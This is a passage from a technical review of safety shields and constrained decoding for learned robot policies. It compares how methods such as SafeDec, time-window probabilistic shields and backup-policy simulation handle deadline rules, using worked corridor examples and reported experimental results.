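The method returns to free choice as soon as some action passes the test again, so the robot can take new risks each time its chance of success recovers, and its overall chance can fall below the required level. For example, a robot might start at cell 6 with 10 steps left, under a policy that moves away from the charger whenever it is allowed to. If the first four moves of the go-to policy succeed, the robot is at cell 2 with six steps left, the worst outcome of any action has a bound of 0.919, and the policy regains control. If the policy then moves away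 and every slip leads away from the charger or leaves the robot in place, the overall chance of success from the start is about 0.895, below the required 0.9. The proof in the 2021 paper sorts runs by when the last free choice occurred and does not appear to account for this.

### The drone experiments

In the simulations, the success rates still exceeded the required level. A drone on an 8 by 8 grid had to pick up a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base. It had a window of 20 steps for each part and 62 steps in total, and it earned rewards for flying over certain cells on the way. Each action had its intended effect with probability 0.9. With a required probability of 0.7, the drone completed the task in 341,060 of 400,000 learning episodes, or 85.3%. An ordinary learning agent that received rewards only for completing the task had a success rate of 35.8% over its whole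 training, because it failed so often at the start.

Aksaray and colleagues then varied the required probability and the assumed value of ε. The true slip probability stayed at 0.1.

| Assumed ε | Success, 50% required | Success, 60% required | Success, 70% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.1% | 69.0% | 83.9% |
| 0.15 | 75.8% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| 0.20 | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Overestimating the slips made the drone more reliable but reduced its reward from 205.8 in the least cautious setting to 130.6 in the most cautious.

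As the three windows grew from 20 to 40 steps, the number of states in the product rose from 9,548 to 18,788, roughly in proportion to the episode length. The time to build the product rose faster, from 3.4 to 22.7 seconds.

The guarantee covers a relaxed version of the task, in which the time windows for individual parts may be extended as long as the whole task finishes on time. This doesn't affect a single deadline like the charger rule. But if the drone must pick up its package by step 20, the method may allow a pickup at step 30 followed by a quick delivery.

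### Keeping the original windows

*Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) removed the relaxation. Its automaton has a failure state for every missed window, so it can also express "stay in this region throughout", which the 2021 method could not handle. The method assumes a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability.

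They replace the formula for P with a backward calculation. At the final step T, f is 1 for states where the robot has satisfied the rule and 0 for the rest. At earlier steps,

f(s, t) = max over actions a of [ min over p of Σ p(s′) f(s′, t+1) ],

where p ranges over all probabilities of the next state s′ that respect the limits for a. This is the earlier calculation of the sets V(k) with a guaranteed probability in place of yes or no.

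Suppose a robot is one move from the charger with three steps left, and each move succeeds with probability at least 0.9. In the worst case, it docks on the first move with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to cell 2. From there, both remaining moves have to succeed, which has probability 0.81, so f = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981. The 2021 formula gives 0.972, because it also counts slips that would happen after the robot has docked.

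The pruning rule removes any action that could lead to a state where f is below the required probability. In the basic, *one-shot* version, once no action is left, the robot follows the safest policy until it has satisfied or broken the safety requirement, even if f rises above the required probability again. A tight time window early in the episode can therefore prevent the learned policy from choosing actions for most of the episode.

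The *multi-shot* version divides the episode into stretches and gives each a required probability, with the product of these probabilities equal to the overall requirement. The policy can regain control at the start of each stretch. With four equal stretches and an overall requirement of 0.9, each stretch needs about 0.974.

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on a 6 by 6 grid with a four-part delivery task, 35 steps per episode, and moves that succeeded with probability 0.97. With the correct slip probability and a required probability of 0.9, the one-shot robot completed the task in 91.8% of 10,000 test episodes and collected an average reward of 20.9. The multi-shot robot completed it in 97.8% and collected an average of 49.8. The one-shot robot's pick-up window of 8 steps had forced it onto the safest policy almost immediately. Both versions exceeded the required probability in all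 nine combinations of settings.

Lin and colleagues trained their policies by Q-learning, which stores a value for every state and action. But the proof depends only on the lists of allowed actions and the rule for switching to the safest policy, so the guarantee would also hold for a neural network that had to choose from the same lists. Listing the states is again the obstacle, because a household robot's surroundings have far more of them than a 6 by 6 grid.

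### Searching a fixed number of steps ahead

Some shields avoid the table by searching during the run. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) introduced *bounded prescience shielding*, which uses the game's simulator as the model. The shield tries out sequences of actions up to a fixed length H and overrides the policy's action if every sequence that starts with it leads to a violation within H steps. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) points out that this shield fails if the violation comes more than H steps after the action that caused it, and likens classical shielding to a search with an infinite horizon.

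The corridor robot that keeps moving away has to turn round at step 20 to meet the deadline at step 60. The shield detects this in time only if H is at least 40. With H = 5, the value in the Atari experiments, it first detects a problem at step 55, when the robot is at cell 75.

Trying every sequence of 40 actions would mean checking 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possibilities. Together, these sequences reach only 1,681 combinations of cell and step. A backward calculation evaluates each combination once, so it can handle distant deadlines that a search over action sequences can't.

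In the Atari tests, a five-step search was enough for rules that are broken soon after the mistake. Two trained agents satisfied all of these rules over 30 runs each, with no further training. But the amount of computation grew exponentially with H, and one rule in the game *Bowling* would have needed a search hundreds of frames long.

He and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model and the full search with a sample of possible futures. Their shield intervenes if too many of these futures contain a violation. This allows a longer horizon but gives up the formal guarantee. The futures follow the agent's own policy, which can be a problem for deadlines. The corridor policy almost never reaches the charger, so a sample that extends to step 60 would predict failure from the start, whatever the robot did next, even though the robot has 40 steps of slack. If no action looks safe,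 their shield picks one at random. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) instead trains a separate safe policy to take over, along with value estimates that extend the prediction beyond the sampled steps.

*Probabilistic logic shields* adjust the policy's probabilities instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that moving away, waiting and moving towards the charger are safe with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The corridor policy's 70%, 20% and 10% then become 40%, 34% and 26%, and the chance of a safe action rises from 35% to 52%. Moving away remains the most likely action, so this kind of shield reduces the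 risk of missing a deadline without ruling it out.

Their software compiles the safety rules into a circuit that computes these probabilities from noisy sensor readings. Yang and colleagues measured how the circuit grows in a version of *Pacman* when the rules cover more steps:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (s) | Evaluation (s) | Normalised violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
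| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking two or three steps ahead made the agent safer. Adding a fourth step made the circuit 45 times larger and raised evaluation time to 27 seconds, so this encoding could not look ahead anywhere near the 40 steps the corridor robot needs.

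## What does one-step constrained decoding catch, and what does it miss?

Shields that look far ahead need tables, circuits or searches that grow with the deadline. SafeDec avoids this growth by predicting only one step. Kapoor and colleagues first posted it in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Evaluating a rule takes about 10⁻⁵ seconds per time step. The strict version of SafeDec never broke a rule in their main tests, but none of those rules had a deadline.

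### Masking tokens and masking actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z(i), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens j.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. Setting the logits of all other tokens to −∞ gives them probability zero.

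*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) defines a token as allowed if some further text would complete the output correctly. For example, a model writing JSON may open a bracket because it can close the bracket later. The test depends on what can follow the token, but it accepts a completion of any length.

A robot's policy outputs actions, but the rule is about positions. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, a web page by SafeDec's developers, gives the example of a robot that must not enter the bedroom while carrying food. SafeDec therefore runs every candidate action through a motion model and tests the predicted position. The model treats the robot as a unicycle, which has a position and a heading and can drive or turn. *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, instead uses linear temporal logic without time limits to mask steps of a symbolic plan, such as "go to the yellow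 room".

### The distribution SafeDec aims for

Kapoor and colleagues first define what a perfect decoder would do. Let a be a whole sequence of actions and π(a) the policy's probability of producing it. The ideal distribution is

Q(a) = π(a) · 1[a satisfies φ] / Σ π(a′) · 1[a′ satisfies φ], summed over all sequences a′,

where 1[…] is 1 if the resulting trajectory satisfies the rule φ and 0 if it does not. Sequences that break the rule get probability zero, and the others keep their original proportions.

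The probability of a next step under Q is the model's probability for that step times the chance that the rest of the sequence will satisfy the constraint, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this for language models. Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 1 with two steps left, and the policy has a 70% chance of moving away from the charger, a 20% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of moving towards the charger.

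- Moving towards the charger docks the robot at once: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- After waiting, the robot must move towards the charger on the last step: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- After moving away, it cannot arrive in time: 0.7 × 0 = 0.

Rescaled, the ideal probabilities are 83% for moving towards the charger, 17% for waiting and 0% for moving away. (Removing "away" and rescaling would leave moving towards the charger at 33%, a distortion typical of step-by-step masking.)

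Computing Q is rarely practical. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), it requires the total probability of all valid continuations. The corridor has 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, action sequences of 60 steps. If the policy's probabilities depended only on the cell, a backward calculation could find the total without listing every sequence, but a real policy's later probabilities depend on camera images that the robot has not yet taken.

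### Hard masking and soft reweighting

SafeDec replaces the ideal distribution with a test at each step. For every action i, it predicts the next state x̂(i) = f(x(t), i) and adds it to the trajectory so far. The strict version, hard constrained decoding, then sets

z′(i) = −∞ if (x(0), …, x(t), x̂(i)) violates φ, and z′(i) = z(i) otherwise.

The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, as they do under a preemptive shield. Kapoor and colleagues prefer removing actions before the policy chooses to correcting its choice afterwards, because the model bases later actions on earlier ones, so replacing an action can leave its internal state inconsistent with what the robot did.

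The soft version, robustness constrained decoding, makes safer actions more likely without removing any:

r(i) = ρ((x(0), …, x(t), x̂(i)), φ)

w(i) = exp(α · r(i))

z′(i) = z(i) + β · w(i)

Here ρ is the robustness of the extended trajectory, α sets how sharply the weight depends on ρ, and β sets how strongly the weight affects the logits.

Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 49 and must never enter the bedroom, which begins at cell 50. Moving away from the charger gives a robustness of −0.5. Waiting and moving towards the charger both give 0.5, because the minimum over the trajectory includes the current cell. With α = 1, the weights are 0.61 for moving away and 1.65 for the other two actions. The policy's 70% chance of entering the bedroom falls to 45% with β = 1, to 9% with β = 3 and to 0.007% with β = 10, but it never reaches zero.

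Kapoor and colleagues consider the soft version useful when the motion model is slightly wrong. An action that appears to cross a boundary by a centimetre may be safe in reality. The soft version leaves such actions available, so the robot sometimes takes actions that do break the rule.

### Results in simulated homes

The tests used AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, in which a robot follows instructions such as "find a mug". They covered three pretrained policies: SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths; PoliFormer, which learned largely by reinforcement learning; and Flare, which combines pretraining with fine-tuning. The software placed the regions R for each rule at random.

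| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G (not R₁ and … and not R_N) | Never enter a forbidden region |
| Geofence | G (R₁ or … or R_N) | Always stay in an allowed region |
| Ordering | (G not R₂) or (not R₂ U R₁) | Stay out of R₂ until R₁ has been visited, or forever |
| No return | G (R₀ ⇒ G (not R₀ ⇒ G not R₀)) | After leaving R₀, never go back |

Kapoor and colleagues also tested a filter that substituted a default action, such as turning in place, when the model predicted that the policy's chosen action would break the rule. They ran each combination of rule, policy and method for 200 episodes. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of episodes that satisfied the rule, then the percentage that completed the task, averaged over the three policies.

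| Rule | No constraint | Filter | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 74.8 / 82.3 | 100 / 75.3 | 100 / 77.3 | 87.8 / 80.7 |
| Geofence | 73.0 / 81.3 | 100 / 68.7 | 100 / 72.2 | 87.0 / 76.3 |
| Ordering | 73.0 / 80.7 | 100 / 68.8 | 100 / 72.0 | 91.7 / 77.5 |
| No return | 82.7 / 79.8 | 100 / 69.7 | 100 / 72.3 | 95.3 / 77.2 |

Hard masking produced no violations in 2,400 episodes. It reduced average task success by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with the unconstrained policies, but this overstates the loss because a robot that enters a forbidden region still counts as successful if it completes the task. Under the avoidance rule, at most 74.8% of unconstrained runs could have completed the task without a violation, compared with 77.3% that did so with hard masking.

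The filter blocks the same actions as hard masking but always replaces them with a default action. Hard masking completed more tasks in all twelve combinations, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. A success rate near 75% over 200 episodes has a margin of error of about 6 points, so no single difference is convincing, but the fact that all twelve favor hard masking suggests it has a small, real advantage.

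Soft reweighting worked better for some policies than for others. Under the avoidance rule, it raised the share of episodes without a violation from 72% to 93% for SPOC, but only from 75.5% to 83% for Flare. Flare still broke the rule in 17% of episodes, which is too often to call the rule enforced if a single violation would be serious.

### Combining it with safety training

SafeVLA is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with explicit costs for unsafe behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues wrote STL rules for fragile and dangerous objects, and compared SafeVLA with Flare on both kinds using SafeVLA's own cost measure, where lower is safer.

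| Policy | Cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA with hard masking | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| SafeVLA with soft reweighting | 0.060 | 86.0% |
| Flare | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| Flare with hard masking | 0.115 | 84.0% |
| Flare with soft reweighting | 0.155 | 79.0% |

Hard masking reduced cost by 93% for SafeVLA but only 40% for Flare, so it works well in combination with SafeVLA. Even a perfect mask may not reduce the cost to zero, because the STL rules may not cover everything the cost measure includes.

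### Noise and the strength of the correction

In another test, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of 0.01 metres (5% of a forward step) and 1 degree (3.3% of a 30-degree turn) to each step of the motion. They report that rule satisfaction fell only slightly for all three policies. A one-step check should tolerate such errors fairly well because each prediction starts from the robot's latest measured state, so errors don't build up as they do in long predictions.

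For PoliFormer, raising β to 10 improved both rule satisfaction and task success, but higher values improved rule satisfaction while reducing task success. For Flare, every increase in β improved rule satisfaction and reduced task success. β therefore has to be tuned for each policy.

### Why hard masking never failed

The avoidance and geofence rules depend only on where the robot is now. The other two also depend on its history. Whether the robot may enter R₂ depends on whether it has already visited R₁, and whether it may enter R₀ depends on whether it has been there and left. SafeDec handles both kinds of rule because it tests the whole trajectory so far along with the predicted next position. Under all four rules, a violation becomes unavoidable only on the step where it occurs. For example, a robot that has not yet visited R₁ can approach R₂ without breaking the rule until it crosses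 the boundary, and one predicted step is enough to detect the crossing.

All four rules also leave the robot a harmless action, turning in place. They refer only to its position, which turning does not change, so a robot that has kept the rule so far can turn forever without breaking it. The mask therefore always allows at least one action, and with a correct motion model, a robot that starts without a violation never commits one.

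*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) identifies the corresponding assumption behind step-by-step masking in language models, which is that any error-free text can be extended by at least one token without causing an error. If every token leads to an error, the decoder has to go back and change earlier tokens, which a robot cannot do with moves it has already made.

Under a deadline, the robot has no harmless fallback action, because every turn or wait uses up one unit of slack. A filter that turned the robot in place whenever it detected a problem would make the robot reach the charger too late.

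### The mask in the corridor

Suppose the hard mask has to enforce F[0,60] *charger*, and a trajectory "violates" the formula when no continuation can satisfy it. Any trajectory that ends before step 60 then passes this test, even if the robot has not docked. The table shows a robot that starts at cell 20 and moves away from the charger whenever it can.

| Step | Cell | Slack | Actions that can still lead to the charger in time | Actions the mask allows |
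|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | all three | all three |
| 19 | 39 | 2 | all three | all three |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | towards the charger | all three |
| 21 | 41 | −2 | none | all three |
| 58 | 78 | −76 | none | all three |
| 59 | 79 | −78 | none | none |

At step 20, the robot has to turn round, but the mask allows all three actions because the predicted trajectory ends at step 21. The mask first blocks an action at step 59, when the predicted state falls on the deadline. A robot at cell 1 would then have to move towards the charger. From any cell further away, all three actions violate the rule, so every logit becomes −∞ and the softmax divides zero by zero. The software then needs a fallback, but no fallback can bring the robot from cell 79 to the charger in one step.

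The mask therefore helps only a robot that is one move from the charger at step 59. If the corridor policy keeps its probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, its chance of ever reaching cell 1 is (1/7)¹⁹, which is less than 1 in 10¹⁶.

Changing the definition of "violates" does not solve the problem. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* distinguishes several ways of judging an unfinished trajectory. The table uses the *weak* view, under which the formula counts as true if some continuation would satisfy it. A *neutral* view can evaluate the trajectory as if it ended at the last recorded step. The two views agree on SafeDec's four rules, because a robot that has not broken one of these rules would satisfy it if the run ended now. They disagree on the charger rule. A robot that started at cell 20 would not have docked if the run ended at step 1, so under the neutral view the mask blocks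 all three actions from the start.

Current monitoring software such as *mstlo* (2026) offers several evaluation methods, but none accounts for how far the robot can travel in the remaining steps.

### Soft reweighting before the deadline

The soft version needs a robustness value for each action, even when most of the time window still lies in the future. SafeDec calculates robustness with *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a software library designed for fast evaluation. When a time window extends past the end of the data, the library fills the gap with a value the user chooses, such as the last recorded value or a large negative number. SafeDec's own rules don't require this choice because their operators have no time windows and so cover only the recorded trajectory.

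For F[0,60] *charger*, both ways of filling the gap give the same score, which depends only on the robot's closest distance to the charger so far. At step 0, from cell 20, moving towards the charger scores −18.5, while waiting and moving away both score −19.5. The right direction scores higher, but with α = 1 and β = 10, the adjusted logits differ by less than 10⁻⁷.

Once the robot has moved away, even this preference disappears. In cell 40 at step 20, all three actions score −19.5, because none would bring the robot closer to the charger than it was at the start. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the robot still moves away with probability 70%, at the one step where doing so makes the deadline impossible to meet.

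Scoring each action by the upper end of a monitor's robustness interval doesn't help either. Without a motion model for the rest of the window, the upper end stays at 0.5 for every action until step 59.

The choice of filler matters when a window has not opened yet. For F[50,60] *charger*, a large negative filler again gives all three actions the same score at step 0. Repeating the last value gives −18.5, −19.5 and −20.5, so moving towards the charger scores best. But this amounts to assuming that the robot will stand still until the deadline, and the scores would be the same at step 45 as at step 0. A large enough β would push the robot towards the charger from the beginning, even with plenty of time left, while a small one might not push it hard enough when time runs short.

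The same assumption causes trouble for the doorway rule, G[30,40] not *doorway*. Suppose the robot is at cell 10 at step 5. The doorway area covers cells 9 to 11, so the robot will still be in it after any single move. If the software repeats that position up to step 40, all three actions appear to break the rule and the hard mask blocks them all, even though the robot needs only two steps to leave and has 25 before the rule takes effect at step 30.

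### Where the limit lies

Kapoor and colleagues restrict SafeDec to STL safety rules "without liveness operators". This excludes the charger rule, which uses "eventually", even though its deadline makes it a safety property. The restriction allows the doorway rule, which uses only "always", but a one-step mask can fail on that rule too. Under the weak view, the mask lets the robot wait at cell 10 until step 29, when it is too late to leave. The claim that SafeDec's actions "provably satisfy" the specification under the assumed motion model therefore also requires that, in every situation where the robot has not yet broken the rule, at least one action avoids breaking it at the next step. Turning in place meets this condition for the four tested rules.

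SafeDec checks the trajectory only up to the predicted state at the step being decoded. The paper can suggest a longer lookahead because it writes the logits as z(t+k), with k running over a planning horizon, and describes masking actions that lead to future violations. But even if the policy planned 60 actions in advance, the decoder would accept the first 59 and detect the missed deadline only at the last one, with no way to revise the earlier choices. In the experiments, the policies output probabilities for one action at a time.

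Yüksel and Aksaray describe SafeDec as limited to "invariance-type constraints", whose violation can be detected from a single transition. In the narrow sense, an invariant is a condition on the current state that must always hold. The avoidance and geofence rules are invariants in this sense, and SafeDec's developers report tests of only those two on their web page. Yüksel and Aksaray cite SafeDec under the title of an earlier version, which may explain why they describe it this way. The current version also has ordering and no-return rules, which are not invariants in the narrow sense because they depend on where the robot has been.

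These two rules can still be written as invariants if the state includes the relevant history. "Stay out of R₂ until R₁ has been visited" then becomes "never be in R₂ while R₁ is unvisited". In this wider sense, all four rules are invariants. Yüksel and Aksaray's main criticism is correct either way, because a one-step prediction isn't enough to determine whether the robot will reach a place in time.

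### Deadlines in text generation

Language models face a similar problem when the output has a maximum length. An ordinary grammar mask allows any token that can still lead to grammatical output, even if that output would exceed the limit. Kato and Tarashima tested this on 100 tasks that required JSON output, with a limit 10% above the reference answer's length. Two small language models, with existing masks or none, produced valid JSON in 1% to 36% of cases. The main cause of failure was unnecessary white space, which the grammar always allows but which uses up tokens, much as waiting uses up steps in the corridor.

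TruncProof adds the length limit to the condition for allowing a token. Roughly, a token may come next only if

tokens written so far + 1 + tokens needed to finish ≤ limit.

TruncProof estimates in advance how many tokens are needed to finish each part of the grammar, which takes about 5 seconds. During generation, it adds up the estimates for the parts that are still open. Each estimate corresponds to a real sequence of tokens, so a valid ending within the token limit is always available. All of TruncProof's outputs were valid JSON, with an overhead of 1.4 to 3.9 milliseconds per token when the model took the most likely allowed token.

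Valid output was often wrong. With this simple method of choosing tokens, only 2% of one model's answers and 21% of the other's matched the reference. Searching over possible continuations raised these figures to 41% and 58% but made generation 11 to 20 times slower.

TruncProof still decides on one token at a time, but unlike an ordinary mask, it checks whether the remaining token budget is enough to finish the output. A robot's mask could make a similar check if it had the number of steps needed to satisfy the rule from each predicted next state. For JSON, the grammar supplies the equivalent number of tokens, but a robot's number of steps depends on the map, the robot's motion and what it has already done.

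## How can each action be checked against the rest of the window?

Software can use simulation to find out how many steps a robot still needs to reach its charger. Starting from the state an action would lead to, it simulates a second controller, called a backup policy, which is designed only to reach the charger, and checks whether the robot arrives on time. Roboticists first used backup policies to stop learned controllers from crashing or falling over, and the same check works for deadlines with a few changes.

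### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the example of a walking robot that has learned to run as fast as possible and must not fall over. His shield lets it run only while a backup policy could still bring it safely to a stop. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
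2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. It accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely and passes through no unsafe state on the way. Otherwise, the robot takes the backup policy's action.

States that pass this test are *recoverable*. A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because accepted actions and the backup policy's actions both lead to another recoverable state. The learned policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes.

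The check requires one simulation of at most N steps per decision, instead of a table that covers every state in advance. If the simulation runs too long, the shield can stop it and treat the state as unrecoverable, which reduces performance but not safety.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. He trained the policy on runs of 200 steps and then ran it for 1,000. Almost none of the states it visited were safe without a shield, but all of them were with one. He also tried a shield whose backup policy could hold the pole steady near a resting position but could not bring it back there, and this version was just as safe, but the cart barely moved.

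A backup policy that only brakes can also keep a robot from its goal. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. Whenever it approached the first opening, the standard shield pushed it back outside. They added a planner that searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding action that keeps the agent in recoverable states. In the hardest version of this task, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0.

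Across eight tests with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 21 times per episode with the planner and 90 times without it, according to the paper's results table. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) The policy also learned from the planner during training, so these figures don't show how a planner would affect a policy that has already finished training. Planning took 0.4 seconds at each step where the shield intervened.

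The planner improves what happens after the shield rejects an action, but it does not make the shield accept more actions. The original backup policy must still be able to recover from every state in the plan.

### Simulating to the end of the window

In model predictive shielding, the simulation always has N steps to succeed. With a deadline, the number of simulated steps has to shrink as time passes, or the deadline would move back by one step at every decision. The simulation must also account for what the robot has already done.

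Yüksel and Aksaray use a backup policy that receives the robot's position, the time and a record of the robot's progress on the rule. For each action the robot could take, their software predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there to the last step of the time window. It adds this simulated future to the trajectory already driven and computes the robustness of the combined trajectory. The action scores 1 if the robustness is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the combined trajectory is complete, the calculation needs no filler values.

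Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 40 at step 20, and its backup policy moves one cell towards the charger at every step.

| Action at step 20 | Cell at step 21 | Backup policy would dock at step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the charger | 39 | 60 | 1 |
| Wait | 40 | 61 | 0 |
| Away from the charger | 41 | 62 | 0 |

A mask based on a one-step prediction allows all three actions here. This check finds the only one that still meets the deadline.

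### The smallest change to the policy

Yüksel and Aksaray then look for the new action probabilities π that are closest to the policy's own probabilities π₀. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over all actions a,

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The constraint is that the average score under π must be at least δ. They set δ = 1, so that every action with a positive probability must have a score of 1. A lower value would not enforce the rule. With δ = 0.9, the robot could have a 10% chance of taking a failing action at each step, and after ten such steps its chance of having avoided one would be only 35%.

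Let S be the set of actions that score 1, and let Z be the total probability that the policy gives them. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) / Z if a is in S, and π*(a) = 0 otherwise.

Yüksel and Aksaray derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. For actions in S, π₀(a) equals Z · π*(a), so every π that meets the constraint satisfies

D(π ‖ π₀) = D(π ‖ π*) − ln Z.

The term −ln Z does not depend on π, and the other term reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. Like hard masking in SafeDec, the optimisation therefore removes the failing actions and rescales the rest. The two methods differ in how they decide which actions fail.

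The derivation also gives the size of the change, −ln Z. At cell 40 in the table, the corridor policy gives the only remaining action a probability of 10%, so the change is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If all actions pass, the change is zero.

In the full algorithm, the learned policy acts freely once the robot has satisfied the rule. If no action passes the check, the robot takes the backup policy's action. If the learned policy ends its own task before the rule is satisfied, the backup policy takes over and satisfies the rule.

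### Why the rule holds to the end

The guarantee holds only if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts and the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state.

Under these assumptions, switching to the backup policy at any step would produce a complete trajectory that satisfies the rule. This is true at the start by the second assumption. If it is true at step t, at least the backup policy's own action passes the check, because simulating it gives the same trajectory that was already known to satisfy the rule. Any other action that passes also has a simulated future that satisfies the rule. Whichever passing action the robot takes, it reaches the predicted state by the first assumption, so the property also holds at step t + 1. At the last step of the window, no future remains to simulate, and the robot's actual trajectory satisfies the rule.

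The argument holds only if the backup policy always takes the same action in the same situation. If it chose at random, one successful simulation would not show that the next would succeed. Yüksel and Aksaray train their backup policies by reinforcement learning, but at run time the robot always takes the action that the policy rates highest.

A trained backup policy has no proof that it works from every state, but the argument holds without one. One simulation before the robot starts shows whether the second assumption holds, and the later checks reject any action that leads to a state where the backup policy fails.

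Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that shields checking only the states reachable within a fixed horizon guarantee safety only up to that horizon. This is a weakness for a rule like "never collide", but not for a rule with a last step, such as the charger rule, because nothing that happens after step 60 can change whether the robot satisfied it.

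The first assumption is harder to meet on a real robot. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to random disturbances and acknowledges that no shield can guarantee safety in general under such disturbances.

### Tests in a simulated house

Yüksel and Aksaray tested their method in AI2-THOR with SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, the same three policies Kapoor and colleagues used. In a first demonstration, they told Flare to "find an alarm clock" in a house with one clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. They ran it once without a rule and once under each of two rules.

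| Rule | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| None | Went straight to the bedroom and found the clock there |
| Reach the charger within 150 steps and stay for 10; keep out of the bedroom through step 160 | Docked, then found the clock in the bathroom |
| The same docking rule, but check the stove first; keep out of the bathroom through step 160 | Faced the stove from the kitchen counter, docked, then found the clock in the bedroom |

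The instruction and the policy were the same in every run, so the routes differed only because of the rule. But the researchers placed the clocks so that one was always in a permitted room, and they tested each rule only once, which is too few runs to show how often the method works.

In the second, more informative experiment, the robot was told to find a laptop. The rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and stay out of two forbidden regions throughout. Yüksel and Aksaray trained two backup policies on a map of the house, one with Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), a reinforcement-learning method for STL tasks, and the other with funnel-based reward shaping. They ran each combination of policy and backup policy 200 times. Every run with the check satisfied the rule, and every run of the unmodified policies broke it. The table gives the percentage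 of runs in which the robot completed its main task.

| Learned policy | Unmodified | With funnel-based backup policy | With TGPO backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Flare | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The 1,200 runs without a violation add little to the proof. The researchers supplied the map, and the forward simulation used the same step sizes and turning angles as the robot, so the first assumption was close to true by design. Corsi and colleagues call their own 100% safety rate "unsurprising" because their shields are correct by construction, and the same applies here. The runs do show that the software works as intended and that both backup policies could satisfy a fairly demanding rule from the start, but not what happens when the map is out of date or a wheel slips.

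Beating the unmodified policies is also easy, since they never received the rule. A simple program could match the 100% by running the backup policy until step 180 and then starting the learned policy. Each run could last up to 500 steps, so the learned policy would still have 320 steps to find the laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray do not test this alternative, so we can't tell how much the robot gains from pursuing both goals at once, which is the main practical reason for adjusting the policy's probabilities instead of running the two policies in sequence.

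The task success rates are the more useful result, because they do not follow from the proof. SPOC's success rate fell the most under both backup policies, and Flare's fell the least. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this to training, since SPOC learned only by imitation, and such policies are known to struggle in situations their demonstrations didn't cover. All the runs took place in one house with the laptop on the same table, so the drops could be quite different elsewhere.

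### When the backup policy is too cautious

The check rejects an action whenever the backup policy would fail afterwards, even if another controller would succeed. Suppose the corridor robot's backup policy moves towards the charger only at even-numbered steps. From step t, it can cover (60 − t)/2 cells, rounded down, before the deadline. A backup policy that moves at every step can cover 60 − t cells.

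If the robot moves away from cell 20 at every step, it is at cell 26 at step 6, and the slow backup policy can still cover 27 cells. The check blocks the seventh move because it would put the robot at cell 27 at step 7, when the backup policy can cover only 26 cells.

| | Full-speed backup policy | Half-speed backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the robot can move away from cell 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Farthest cell it can reach before docking | 40 | 26 |
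| Rule satisfied | always | always |

Suppose the remote is at cell 35. The robot could fetch it in 15 steps and drive to the charger in another 35, arriving with 10 steps to spare. With the slow backup policy, the check never lets the robot past cell 26 until it has docked, so it can fetch the remote only afterwards.

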